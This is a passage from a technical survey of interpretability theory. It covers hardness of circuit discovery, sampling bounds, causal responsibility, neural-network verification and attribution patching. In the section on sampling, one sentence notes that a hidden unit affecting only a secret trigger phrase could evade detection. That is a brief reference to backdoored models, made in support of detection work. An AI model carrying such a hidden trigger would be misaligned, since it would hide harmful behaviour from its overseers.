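Allowing real-valued inputs doesn't remove the difficulty. In *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network maps some input satisfying one set of linear conditions to an output satisfying another, and that this reachability problem stays NP-hard with one hidden layer and a single output. One building block in such proofs is ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), where ε is a small constant. For x between 0 and 1, this sum equals ε only if x is exactly 0 or 1, so a condition on the output can force x to act as a truth value.

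Whether a hidden unit ever changes the score by a given amount is a reachability question. An experimenter can combine the intact network and a copy without the unit into one larger network that gives both the same input and subtracts their outputs. The unit changes the score by at least 0.1 on some input exactly when this larger network can reach an output of at least 0.1 or at most −0.1.

Sälzer and Lange also found that the problem is tractable if the number of ReLU units, k, stays below a fixed limit. Fixing which units are active and which are inactive makes the whole network linear, so standard methods for linear problems can solve the problem in polynomial time for each such pattern, and there are at most 2ᵏ patterns. Exact verification algorithms work by ruling out patterns.

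### Estimating an average by sampling

An experimenter who can accept a small error in the average effect can sample random inputs instead of listing all of them. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, gives the number of inputs needed. Suppose that a unit's effect always lies between −1 and 1. The chance that its average over N independent random inputs misses the true average by ε or more is then at most

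2 exp(−Nε²/2)

With m units, the chance that any of the m estimates misses by that much is at most m times larger. Keeping this chance below δ requires

N ≥ (2/ε²) × ln(2m/δ)

For 10,000 units, a margin of 0.05 and 95 per cent confidence, this gives 800 × ln(400,000), or about 10,300 inputs. The experimenter can use the same inputs for every unit, because the calculation doesn't assume that different units' errors are independent.

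The number of inputs required grows slowly with the number of units, from about 3,000 for one unit to about 14,000 for a million, but reducing the margin from 0.05 to 0.005 requires 100 times as many. Each unit also requires its own run on each input, so measuring all 10,000 units takes about 103 million extra runs. Gradient-based estimates are attractive mainly because they avoid separate runs for each unit.

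The output score must also have a known range. A change in a probability always lies between −1 and 1, but a difference between logits has no fixed limit. Doubling the width of the range quadruples the required number of inputs.

Sampling is consistent with the hardness result because estimating the average to within 0.05 is easier than computing it exactly. If a formula has 100 variables and a single satisfying assignment, the average effect of h is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, and a sample of 10,300 inputs will almost certainly give an estimate of zero. That estimate is well within the margin, but it doesn't distinguish h from a unit that never has any effect. The distinction matters if the one input where h has an effect is a secret phrase that triggers harmful behaviour.

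The guarantee also holds only for the distribution the experimenter sampled from. If the model later receives different kinds of input, the unit's average effect may change.

### The cost of searching through sets

Because units interact, an experimenter may want to remove them in groups. A network with 10,000 units has about 50 million pairs, 167 billion triples, and 2.7 × 10³³ sets of ten. At 1,000 runs per second, testing every unit alone on one input takes 10 seconds, testing every pair takes 14 hours, and testing every triple takes more than five years.

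For any fixed set size k, this exhaustive search takes polynomial time, since the number of sets grows roughly as nᵏ, but an exponent of 10 makes it too slow to use in practice. A problem meets a stricter standard, called fixed-parameter tractability with respect to k, if some algorithm solves it in f(k) × nᶜ steps, where c is the same for every k. The function f can grow very fast, but it doesn't depend on the size of the network. With k = 10 and n = 10,000, an algorithm that takes 2ᵏ × n steps needs about 10 million, while one that takes nᵏ steps needs 10⁴⁰.

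W[1]-hard problems are probably not fixed-parameter tractable, just as NP-hard problems are probably not tractable in the ordinary sense. Both conclusions depend on standard conjectures. A typical W[1]-hard problem is the clique problem, such as finding k people in a social network who all know one another.

### Exact questions about circuits

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) sorted many questions about hidden units into these classes in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They studied multi-layer perceptrons, and their proofs mostly use ReLU units and a yes-or-no output. They define a circuit as a subset of the units and the connections among them, so leaving a unit out amounts to zero ablation. They distinguish local questions, about given inputs, from global questions, about every possible input.

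| Question | Given input | Every input |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency: can a circuit of at most k units give the network's output alone? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Ablation: can removing at most k units change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Clamping: can fixing at most k units at a set value change the output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Patching: can at most k units with activations from another input produce that input's output? | NP-complete | NP-hard |
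| Necessity: is there a set of at most k units that overlaps every sufficient circuit? | NP-hard | NP-hard |
| Robustness: does the output survive the removal of any k units from a chosen group? | coNP-complete | coNP-hard |
| Counting: how many sufficient circuits are there? | #P-complete | #P-hard |

The proof for local sufficiency translates the clique problem into a neural network. Each person becomes a hidden unit in one layer, and each friendship becomes a hidden unit in the next. A friendship unit is active only if the units for both friends are present. To look for three people who all know one another, the designer makes the output require three active friendship units and limits the circuit to eight units. One input unit, one output unit and three friendship units leave only three units for people. Three friendships among three people mean that they all know one another, so a circuit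 of eight units exists exactly when the social network contains such a group.

This network has four layers however large the social network is, so restricting the search to shallow networks doesn't make it easy. The problem also remains W[1]-hard when the parameters include the number of inputs and outputs, the largest weight and the size of the requested circuit. It is fixed-parameter tractable with respect to the total number of units, because an algorithm can try every subset of them, but this only helps with very small networks.

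Ablation and clamping are NP-complete even on a single input, although the experimenter only has to break the behaviour, not reproduce it. Clamping is hard even with one hidden layer. The difficulty is again that units can matter jointly, so testing them one at a time may not reveal which group to remove.

The patching problem is to find a small set of units for denoising. Patching a given set takes one run, but finding the right set is hard, even when the problem is parameterized by the number of patched units.

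A necessary set shares at least one unit with every circuit that could produce the behaviour, so removing the whole set disables the backups as well as the main mechanism. The Name Mover heads in the IOI task are not necessary, even as a group, because backup heads take over when they are removed. To confirm that a set is necessary, an experimenter has to show that no circuit made only of units outside the set can produce the behaviour.

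Robustness is easier to check when the group of units being tested is small. Adolfi and colleagues prove that, for a single input, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable with respect to the size of the group. A group of twenty units has about a million subsets, so an experimenter can test all of them, however large the rest of the network is.

By contrast, finding units that respond to a concept is tractable. Given inputs that contain the concept and inputs that do not, an algorithm can record every unit's activations and keep the units that exceed a threshold on all of the first group and none of the second. It can also check whether changing each of these units on its own alters the behaviour. This takes polynomial time because the algorithm tests each unit separately.

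### Given inputs and every input

The local sufficiency problem is in NP, so a program can efficiently translate it into a satisfiability problem and pass it to a SAT solver, which often works well on large formulas. The global sufficiency problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, so it probably has no similarly efficient translation.

Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this gap partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the model on a test set but not on other inputs. The complexity result explains why ruling out such failures takes a lot of computation. But it isn't needed to explain why a circuit might fit only the inputs used to find it, since matching the model on those inputs doesn't guarantee a match on others.

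Simas (2026), in *Less Is Harder Than More*, studied the input features of a digit classifier that reads an image as 16 blocks, each with one of four values. On the 510 distinct images held out for testing, 11 blocks were enough to determine every prediction. Across all 4¹⁶ possible images, about 4.3 billion, the minimum was 15. Many of those images would never occur in use, so which number matters depends on the inputs the classifier will receive.

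### Approximate answers and quasi-minimal circuits

Adolfi and colleagues show that finding even a nearly smallest circuit is intractable in general for sufficiency, ablation, clamping, patching and necessity. They rule out polynomial-time algorithms that always come within a fixed number of units of the smallest size, and those that get as close to it as the user likes in return for more computing time. For all of these except sufficiency, they also show that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a constant factor of the smallest size, whether that factor is 2 or 100.

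The same results also rule out fast algorithms that are right on all but a few problems, fast randomized algorithms that are right with high probability, and algorithms that are always right and usually fast. Like the other hardness results, these depend on standard conjectures about complexity classes.

All of these results measure approximation by the size of the set. They leave open how much easier the search becomes if the circuit only has to come close to the network's output, for example by recovering 90 per cent of a logit difference. Most published circuits meet only a standard of this kind, so the gap between theory and practice is significant.

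Adolfi and colleagues find a tractable substitute for the minimal circuit, the quasi-minimal circuit. It produces the network's output on a given input and has one known breaking point, a unit whose removal from the circuit changes the output. Every unit in a minimal circuit is a breaking point, but a quasi-minimal circuit may contain any number of unnecessary units.

A binary search finds one:

1. Put the units in any order, and consider removing the first unit, then the first two, and so on until none remain.
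2. With no units removed, the output is correct. With all of them removed, it is wrong.
3. Test the network halfway between these two points. If the output is correct, this becomes the new "correct" end of the range, and otherwise it becomes the new "wrong" end.
4. Repeat until the two ends differ by one unit. The circuit at the "correct" end is quasi-minimal, and the unit that separates the two ends is its breaking point.

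A binary search over 10,000 units takes at most 14 tests. The output may switch between correct and wrong several times along the sequence, but the search still finds one of the switches because it always keeps one correct end and one wrong end.

The result depends heavily on the order of removal. In the running example, y = min(1, h1 + h2) + 0.3 h3, and the clean activations are 1, 0.4 and 1. Suppose the behaviour to preserve is y ≥ 1. If the units are removed in the order h2, h3, h1, the score goes from 1.3 to 1.3, 1.0 and 0, so the search returns h1 alone. If the order is h1, h2, h3, removing h1 lowers the score to 0.7, so the search returns all three units with h1 as the breaking point, although h1 alone would have been enough. Both answers are valid quasi-minimal circuits. Removing the units that seem least important first, for instance by gradient, makes a small circuit more likely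 but doesn't guarantee one.

The circuit-finding algorithm in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* goes through a model's components and removes each one whose removal has little effect. Adolfi and colleagues argue that, because it runs in polynomial time, it is unlikely to solve the hard problem of finding minimal circuits but is well suited to finding quasi-minimal ones. They say this is why such tools often return circuits with superfluous parts, and why the results vary between tasks and settings.

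Removing units one at a time would leave no unnecessary units if removing more units could never repair a broken behaviour. This condition fails in real networks because some components, such as GPT-2 small's Negative Name Mover heads, work against the correct answer. A unit that seems necessary may no longer be needed once such a component is removed.

### Actual causes and degrees of responsibility

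Removing units one at a time misses causes that can substitute for each other, such as two active inputs to an OR gate. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causation covers these causes by allowing changes to other units. In its simplest form, for variables with two values, a unit's activation is a cause of an output if, for some set of other units, changing the set alone leaves the output the same but changing the unit as well alters it.

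Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and blame* quantifies this as a degree of responsibility, equal to 1/(1 + k), where k is the smallest number of other units that must change before the unit becomes decisive. The degree is 0 if the unit is not a cause.

*The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues, 2014) illustrates responsibility with elections. If a candidate wins by 6 votes to 5, every vote for the winner is decisive and has a responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other voters must switch sides before any one vote is decisive, so each vote has a responsibility of 1/6. Similarly, two redundant hidden units each have a responsibility of 1/2, because one must change before the other matters. With a hundred redundant units, each would have a responsibility of 1/100.

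A unit's responsibility depends on how the experimenter turns the output into a yes-or-no event. In the running example, suppose each unit can hold either its clean activation or 0. For the event that y is at least 1, h1 has responsibility 1 and the other two units have 0. For the event that y is at least 0.6, all three have responsibility 1/2. Setting any one unit to 0 doesn't take y below 0.6, but each unit becomes decisive once a suitable other unit is set to 0.

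How hard it is to identify causes depends on the version of the definition:

| Version | Complexity of deciding whether something is a cause |
|---|---|
| Original (2001) | NP-complete for two-valued variables, Σ₂ᵖ-complete in general |
| Updated (2005) | D₂ᵖ-complete |
| Latest (2015) | DP-complete |

A problem in DP combines an NP condition with a coNP condition, and a problem in D₂ᵖ combines a Σ₂ᵖ condition with a Π₂ᵖ condition. Identifying a cause involves two conditions because a cause may consist of several variables. The first is that some change to those variables alters the outcome, and the second is that no smaller group of variables would be enough.

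*Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) shows that the problem gets easier if the variables don't influence one another. The paper treats each pixel as a variable, either visible or masked, and looks for a minimal set of visible pixels that restores the original label. Checking whether a proposed set is minimal is coNP-complete, while checking a single pixel takes polynomial time. Units within one layer of a feedforward network don't influence one another either, so the same reasoning should apply to them, but not to units spread across several layers. Since exact explanations are intractable, the paper's software finds sets that are sufficient but may not be minimal. In the experiments, these sets averaged between 3 and 5 per cent of the image.

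Computing the exact degree of responsibility is harder than answering a single yes-or-no question in NP. Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman prove in *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?* that, for two-valued variables, it is as hard as any problem that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve with a logarithmic number of calls to an NP solver. The algorithm for computing responsibility uses these calls to run a binary search for the smallest k.

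High degrees of responsibility are easier to detect. To decide whether a unit's responsibility is at least 1/2, an experimenter only needs to test the unit alone and paired with each other unit. With 10,000 units, that takes about 10,000 tests for one unit and 50 million for all of them. Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman give a linear-time algorithm for formulas in which every variable appears only once. Hidden units rarely fit that pattern because each usually feeds many units in the next layer.

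A Shapley value averages a unit's effect over all the orders in which units could be added. Computing it exactly is similarly difficult because the average covers exponentially many sets of units.

### Worst cases and trained networks

All these hardness results concern the worst case. They show that, assuming the standard conjectures, no fast algorithm can handle every network. The proofs use networks designed to contain a formula or a social network, and training may never produce anything similar. Satisfiability is NP-complete, yet SAT solvers routinely handle large formulas from engineering because those formulas have structure that the solvers can use. Trained networks could also have structure that makes them easier to analyze.

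Adolfi and colleagues reply that researchers still know little about the structure of these problems in trained networks, so worst-case analysis shows what is achievable without extra assumptions. They add that experiments support the worst-case analysis, since current methods often return circuits that don't match the model's behaviour, contain unnecessary parts or disagree with one another. They also note that one kind of structure, redundancy, would make sufficient circuits easier to find, but each additional circuit would be a competing explanation of the same behaviour.

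The experimental part of this reply is weaker than the theorems. A search method can give poor circuits because the method is poor or because the researchers chose an unsuitable replacement value or output score, so poor circuits don't show that the problem is hard on trained networks. Showing that would require evidence that even the best exact algorithms slow down exponentially on them.

The theorems also don't imply that small, useful circuits are hard to find. One such circuit is the set of about 200 units for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, and checking that it works takes only one run per prompt. The claims that are hard to verify are that no smaller set would work, that no separate set would work equally well, or that the circuit matches the model on every possible input. A researcher who makes one of these claims about a particular network needs an exhaustive check or a proof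 for that network.

Such a proof can be feasible if the model has known structure. Simas could settle the question for all 4.3 billion possible images because the digit classifier was a decision tree. Each leaf of the tree covers a box of input values that all get the same prediction. An auditor can test whether some blocks are dispensable by looking for two boxes that have different predictions but overlap on all the remaining blocks, which takes far less work than checking every image. A typical neural network has no such short list of boxes. A ReLU network divides its inputs into regions where it is linear, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of units.

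## Exact and certified answers on small networks

A neural network verifier is a program that can prove a statement about every input in a region. The problem is NP-hard, so a verifier may take exponentially long on some networks, but on small ones it often finishes within a minute. The statement has to be mathematically precise. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, notes that it is hard to define which pictures show a dog, but easy to formalize the claim that small changes to a given picture do not change its label. The claim that a circuit matches the network it came from is also easy to formalize.

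### Proving a statement about a region

A verification problem consists of a network, a region of inputs and a condition that counts as a violation. The region is often a box, such as all images whose pixels each differ by at most 0.01 from those of a given photograph. The property being verified holds if no input in the region produces a violation.

In the running example, y = min(1, h1 + h2) + 0.3 h3, zeroing h2 doesn't change the score on the clean input. Now suppose each unit can vary by up to 0.2 around its clean activation, so that h1 lies between 0.8 and 1.2, h2 between 0.2 and 0.6, and h3 between 0.8 and 1.2. The network computes the capped sum as 1 − r, where r = ReLU(1 − h1 − h2). Zeroing h2 changes r to r′ = ReLU(1 − h1), which lowers the score by r′ − r.

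An exact verifier splits the problem according to which ReLUs are active. Here r is 0 throughout the region, because h1 + h2 is never below 1, so only r′ needs splitting:

- If h1 is at least 1, then r′ = 0 and the score doesn't change.
- If h1 is below 1, then r′ = 1 − h1, which is largest at h1 = 0.8, where the score falls by 0.2.

The exact maximum is therefore 0.2. With k undecided ReLUs, there can be 2ᵏ such cases.

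A relaxed method computes bounds that are guaranteed to contain the true values but may be too wide. The simplest version, interval bound propagation, carries a lowest and a highest value through each layer. In the example, it puts the intact score between 1.24 and 1.36 and the ablated score between 1.04 and 1.36, so the drop can't exceed 0.32. This bound is larger than the true value of 0.2 because the calculation allows h3 to be 1.2 in the intact network and 0.8 in the ablated one.

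The interval bound is tight enough to prove that the drop never exceeds 0.4, but not that it never exceeds 0.25, although both statements are true. The statement that the drop never exceeds 0.1 is false, and the input with h1 = 0.8 is a counterexample.

Branch and bound tightens the bounds by splitting the region and bounding each piece separately. Splitting the range of h3 into four equal pieces lowers the bound on the drop to 0.23, which proves the statement about 0.25. A verifier can also express its bounds as linear functions of the inputs, so that the two copies of 0.3 h3 cancel and no splitting is needed. α,β-CROWN, which combines both methods, came first in the field's annual competition (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

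A verifier returns "unknown" if it runs out of time or its bounds remain inconclusive. An "unknown" result is not evidence of a violation. The competition awards 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample, gives none for an "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong answer.

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) gives an example of an unknown result. For a small transformer trained to close quotation marks and brackets, the verifier could neither prove that small changes to the final residual stream left the answer unchanged nor find a change that altered it. The proof method required the model's normalization step to stay on one branch of its formula, but for half of the inputs a small change could cross to another branch. After Somani retrained the model without normalization, the verifier proved that the answer stayed the same at every size of change tested.

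### Circuits that match a network over a region

Researchers usually test a circuit by comparing it with the full network on a sample of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, instead use a verifier to compare them over a continuous region. Their simpler guarantee is input robustness. A circuit C is input-robust over a region Z, with tolerance δ, if

|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every input z in Z

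Here f_G is the full network's score, and f_C is the circuit's score when the units outside it hold fixed values, such as zero. In the running example, the circuit that leaves out only h2 matches the full network exactly on the clean input. Over the region above, it is input-robust with a tolerance of 0.2 but not 0.1.

To check this, Hadad and colleagues use a siamese encoding, which combines the full network and a copy reduced to the circuit into one larger network that gives both the same input. The verifier then bounds the difference between their scores.

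Patching robustness varies the replacement values instead. The circuit runs on a fixed input x, while the excluded units take any set of activations, a, that they jointly produce on some input in Z:

|f_C(x, a) − f_G(x)| ≤ δ for every such a

For this guarantee, the two halves of the encoding have separate inputs. One half runs the full network on an input from the region, and extra connections copy its activations into the units excluded from the circuit.

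A circuit can meet one of the two guarantees and fail the other at the same tolerance. On the clean input of the running example, h1 alone is enough to reach the cap, so h2 can take any value from 0.2 to 0.6 without changing the score. The circuit without h2 is therefore patching-robust with a tolerance of zero, but it needs a tolerance of 0.2 to be input-robust.

### Four grades of minimality

The full network always matches itself, so a certified circuit is informative only if it is small. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality, using a toy network with two binary inputs and six nodes. The output is the XOR of the nodes, which is 1 when an odd number of them are 1.

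| Node | Value |
|---|---|
| v1 | x₂ |
| v2 and v3 | x₁ |
| v4 and v5 | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| v6 | 0 |

Equal nodes cancel in pairs, so the network's output is always x₂. A circuit is faithful here if it also outputs x₂ on all four inputs when every excluded node is set to 0.

| Grade | Requirement | Example | Why it fails the next grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular node breaks the circuit | v1 to v6 | Removing v6 changes nothing |
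| Locally minimal | Removing any one node breaks it | v1, v2, v3 | Removing v2 and v3 together is harmless |
| Subset-minimal | No smaller circuit inside it is faithful | v2, v4 | v1 alone is smaller |
| Cardinally minimal | No smaller circuit anywhere is faithful | v1 | – |

The quasi-minimal example here differs from the paper's, which uses v1 to v5. The paper's example is also locally minimal, because removing any one of those five nodes breaks the circuit.

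### Searching for a minimal circuit

Each step of a search calls the verifier to check faithfulness, so the number of checks largely determines the running time. The table compares three searches on a network with n units and on one with 34 units, the size of the smallest image classifier in the experiments.

| Search | Procedure | Checks | With 34 units | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | Halve the range of removals at each step | About log₂ n | 6 | Quasi-minimal |
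| Greedy | Try to remove each unit once | n | 34 | Passes through a quasi-minimal circuit |
| Exhaustive | Repeat the greedy pass until nothing more can go | Up to n(n + 1)/2 | 595 | Locally minimal |

If every check took 45 seconds, the greedy search would need about 25 minutes and the exhaustive search more than seven hours.

More checks don't always give a smaller circuit. In the XOR network, a greedy pass from v6 down to v1 removes only v6, and further passes remove nothing more. The greedy and exhaustive searches therefore both return five nodes, although one would be enough. Binary search in the same order returns v1, v2 and v3 after two checks, because it happens to try removing v4, v5 and v6 together.

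The greedy search goes wrong here because adding a node to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful, as adding v2 to v1 does. Hadad and colleagues call a faithfulness condition monotonic if adding units never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. One greedy pass is then enough for subset-minimality, because the pass keeps a unit only if removing it made the circuit unfaithful, and under monotonicity every smaller circuit inside an unfaithful one is also unfaithful.

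They prove that the condition is monotonic if three assumptions hold: the circuit has to pass both robustness tests at once, the region for patching contains the region for inputs, and the network's activations are "closed under concatenation". Closure means that if some units take their activations from one input and the rest from another, a single input in the region could have produced all of those activations.

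Closure is a strong requirement. If one unit computes x and another computes 1 − x, for x between 0 and 1, either can equal 1, but not both at once. Hidden units in a trained network usually share inputs, so closure will often fail. When it does, the circuit is still provably robust but no longer guaranteed to be subset-minimal.

Monotonicity also allows a search for the smallest faithful circuit. The search uses blocking sets, which Adolfi and colleagues call necessary sets. Each blocking set shares at least one unit with every faithful circuit. Hadad and colleagues prove that, under monotonicity, the smallest set of units that overlaps every blocking set is also the smallest faithful circuit. Finding this set, called a minimum hitting set, is NP-hard, but existing solvers often do it quickly.

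The running example shows how the search works. Let the behaviour to preserve be y ≥ 0.6, starting from the clean activations and replacing removed units with zero:

1. Removing any single unit leaves y at 0.7 or more, so no blocking set has only one unit.
2. Removing h1 and h2 lowers y to 0.3, and removing h1 and h3 lowers it to 0.4. Both pairs are blocking sets. Removing h2 and h3 leaves y at 1.0.
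3. The smallest set that overlaps both blocking sets is h1 alone.
4. With only h1 left, y is 1.0, so h1 is faithful and no smaller circuit exists.

If the search stops early, it may have missed some blocking sets. The size of the hitting set is then a lower bound on the size of the smallest circuit, and a greedy circuit that matches the bound is provably as small as possible. The bound also depends on monotonicity.

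### Experiments with certified circuits

Hadad and colleagues tested greedy searches on four small image networks. One classifies handwritten digits (MNIST) and has 10,479 parameters and 34 units, including its ten outputs. The other three are convolutional networks that classify traffic signs (GTSRB), classify everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway (TaxiNet). In these three networks, the searches removed whole channels.

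Each search looked for a circuit that worked on three images. The sampling-based version checked only those images, while the certified version required a proof that the circuit worked on every image within a small distance of them. Both versions set excluded components to zero.

| Network | Components | Sampled circuit size | Certified circuit size | Sampled circuits that were robust | Time per certified circuit |
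|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | 8 channels | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 3 minutes |
| MNIST | 34 units | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 channels | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 channels | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 50 minutes |

The sampling-based searches took less than half a second on average. The certified circuits were all necessarily robust, because the method accepts a circuit only with a proof. Most of the sampled circuits failed somewhere in the region, although the certified circuits were only slightly larger. However, three images are a weak test, and a search that also checked deliberately altered images might have removed much of the difference in robustness with far less computation than certification.

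The size of a certified circuit depends heavily on the size of the region. On MNIST, circuits averaged 14.5 of the network's 34 units when each pixel could change by 0.005. When each pixel could change by 0.05, the average rose to 28.8 units, so the circuit was hardly simpler than the full network.

For patching robustness, the researchers compared certified circuits with circuits found by zero and mean ablation. Between 33 and 63 per cent of the circuits found by ablation were robust, depending on the network and the type of ablation. On MNIST, the certified circuits were also smaller, with 17.0 units against 20.0 for zero ablation and 19.2 for mean ablation. They were probably smaller because the replacement values came from images almost identical to the original, so the excluded units still carried much of their usual information. The certificate shows that small fluctuations in those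 units don't matter, which is much weaker than showing that the circuit works without their information.

The reported percentages exclude circuits on which the verifier timed out. Such circuits made up at most 5 per cent of cases in the input tests, but 31 per cent in the CIFAR-10 patching test.

To study minimality, Hadad and colleagues required both kinds of robustness on 50 MNIST images, one at a time, and tested blocking sets of up to three units. Binary search was fastest but left the largest circuits, greedy search found smaller ones, and the blocking-set search was slowest. Some greedy circuits matched the lower bound. A 34-unit network has 6,579 candidate sets of up to three units, and the researchers ran the checks in 14 parallel processes.

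### Finding every actual cause of a prediction

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) also uses branch and bound, to find every minimal cause, in Halpern and Pearl's sense, of a network's prediction. The causes are input variables, not hidden units. The variables are binary, and a known causal model describes how they affect one another.

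In one example, a network gives a loan applicant a risk score of 0.66, and any score of at least 0.5 counts as high risk. The applicant has high expenses, which can lead to negative cashflow in the causal model. Changing expenses from high to low, and letting the variables that depend on them change too, lowers the score to 0.41, so high expenses are a cause of the high-risk classification. Negative cashflow is also a cause, but changing it lowers the score below 0.5 only if another variable, unsecured exposure, is held at its actual value.

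To test a possible cause, the search changes it and either holds each other variable at its actual value or lets that variable respond to the change. Each variable can therefore be changed, held or left to respond, so n variables have about 3ⁿ combinations.

Strobel and colleagues leave some variables' roles undecided so that they can test many of these combinations at once. They use interval bounds to find the range of predictions the combinations could produce. If every prediction in the range stays the same, the search discards the group. If every prediction changes, the search has found a cause. Otherwise, it decides the role of one more variable and repeats the test.

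They tested the method on randomly generated causal models, with a limit of 180 seconds per run:

| Input variables | Median time | Runs that timed out |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.6 s | None |
| 20 | 5.8 s | None |
| 28 | 34.5 s | None |
| 30 | 122.3 s | 33% |
| 32 | 180 s (limit) | 89% |
| 34 | 180 s (limit) | All |

Testing every combination took 92 seconds with 20 variables and always timed out with 22 or more. With 28 variables there are about 2.3 × 10¹³ combinations, so the bounds must have eliminated nearly all of them. The running time still grows exponentially, and a few more variables are enough to exceed the time limit.

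By contrast, enlarging the network from 96 to 8,160 ReLUs hardly changed the median time, which stayed between 3.8 and 4.4 seconds. This suggests that the time depends mainly on the number of combinations of variables, not the size of the network. However, this test used only ten variables, which have at most 59,049 combinations. Since even six variables took 3.6 seconds, much of the time was probably a fixed start-up time. Network size could matter more in a harder search, because interval bounds tend to widen as they pass through more layers.

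The method can handle more variables when it considers only small causes. When Strobel and colleagues limited causes to eight variables, almost all runs with up to 38 variables finished, as did one in nine runs with 56. However, only 59 per cent of the minimal causes in the unrestricted runs had eight variables or fewer.

If each hidden unit can take either its clean or its counterfactual activation, a search for every actual cause among 28 hidden units has as many combinations to check as a search among 28 input variables. Even a small language model has tens of thousands of hidden units.

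### What a certificate covers

A certificate for a circuit holds only for the stated region, tolerance and replacement values. In the input tests, Hadad and colleagues allowed the correct answer's logit to differ between the circuit and the network by up to 2 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and up to 5 on GTSRB. A difference of that size can change which answer ranks first, so these certificates don't guarantee that the circuit and the network give the same label.

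Rounding can also matter, because many verifiers reason about exact real numbers while computers round at every step. Ladner and colleagues explain that a counterexample very close to the boundary may be valid in one program and invalid in another. The 2026 competition placed such borderline cases, where the output condition holds only to within 0.0001, in a separate category.

The largest network in the competition's benchmarks is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. In some of its test problems, only one pixel can vary, which makes the input region much easier to analyze. The vision transformers in the benchmarks have two or three layers, because attention involves products of variables that are hard to bound tightly.

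For language models, Somani directly verified circuits in a transformer with about 8,000 parameters. At the scale of GPT-2 small, he first had to remove the model's normalization steps and replace attention heads with short programs that select positions by fixed rules. The result was a three-connection circuit that selects between a single and a double closing quotation mark. He proved that it is correct on 1,280 listed prompts, and that small changes to its final residual stream don't alter its choice.

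The proof doesn't apply to the original model or to other prompts, and Somani reports a counterexample outside the list. The proof also doesn't show that the modified model depends on the circuit. With both replaced heads removed, the full model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts.

Somani's attempts to find exact circuits without rebuilding the model were less successful. A circuit for closing brackets was right on all 256 prompts used to select it, but on only 247 of 256 new ones. A later version was right on all 512 new prompts, but it included all 144 attention heads.

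*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) provides statistical certificates for larger unmodified models by instead guaranteeing that a circuit stays the same if someone edits the set of examples used to find it. Its procedure runs an ordinary circuit-finding method on many random subsets of the examples and keeps the components that the method selects consistently. For example, if each subset omits each example with probability 0.9 and the method selects a component more than 95 per cent of the time, the paper's formula guarantees, with high statistical confidence, that the component stays in the circuit after any five additions, deletions or substitutions.

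Anani and colleagues applied this to the image models ResNet-101 and ViT-B/16 and to GPT-2 small. Their circuits were often smaller and more accurate than uncertified ones, but they measured this accuracy rather than certifying it. The certificate covers only which components belong to the circuit, so a circuit could be certified as stable and still fail to reproduce the model's behaviour.

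## Estimating every unit's effect from gradients

Verifiers give exact answers only for small or specially modified networks, and in a large model even measuring one unit at a time is slow. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 hidden units in each of its 32 layers, so patching each unit once takes 458,752 runs for a single pair of inputs at one token position. With gradients, an experimenter can estimate all these effects with about as much compute as a few runs.

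### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda introduced, replaces each patching run with a straight-line approximation. Let g(v) be the output score when the network runs on the clean input with one unit held at the value v. If the unit's activation is a on the clean input and b on the counterfactual one, its noising effect is g(a) − g(b). A first-order Taylor expansion around a gives

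g(b) ≈ g(a) + (b − a) × g′(a)

and therefore

NIE ≈ (a − b) × g′(a)

The slope g′(a) is the gradient of the output score with respect to the unit's activation on the clean input. It includes every route from the unit to the output, so the formula estimates the unit's total effect. To estimate the denoising effect (PIE) instead, the experimenter takes the gradient on the counterfactual input, as *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* does. If g is smooth, the error of either estimate is half the squared change in activation times the second derivative of g at some point between a and b.

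Attribution patching saves computation by using backpropagation, the procedure that computes gradients during training. Backpropagation works back from the output score through the layers, so one backward pass gives the slope for every activation at every token position. Attribution patching therefore needs two forward passes, one for each input, and one backward pass, regardless of the number of units, while activation patching needs an extra forward pass for every unit. In the earlier sampling example, with 10,000 units and 10,300 inputs, attribution patching takes about 31,000 passes instead of 103 million. Using more inputs reduces the sampling error but not the error from treating a curve as a straight line.

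*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to individual hidden units, notes that a unit scores highly only if its activation differs between the two inputs and the prediction is sensitive to that difference.

When the reference value is zero, the counterfactual run is unnecessary and the formula becomes gradient times activation. In the running example, y = min(1, h1 + h2) + 0.3 h3, with clean activations of 1, 0.4 and 1. The sum h1 + h2 is 1.4, above the cap of 1, so a slight change in either unit leaves the score unchanged. The gradients are therefore 0, 0 and 0.3, and multiplying them by the activations gives estimates of 0, 0 and 0.3. The true noising effects are 0.6, 0 and 0.3, so the estimates are correct for h2 and h3 but miss the entire effect of h1.

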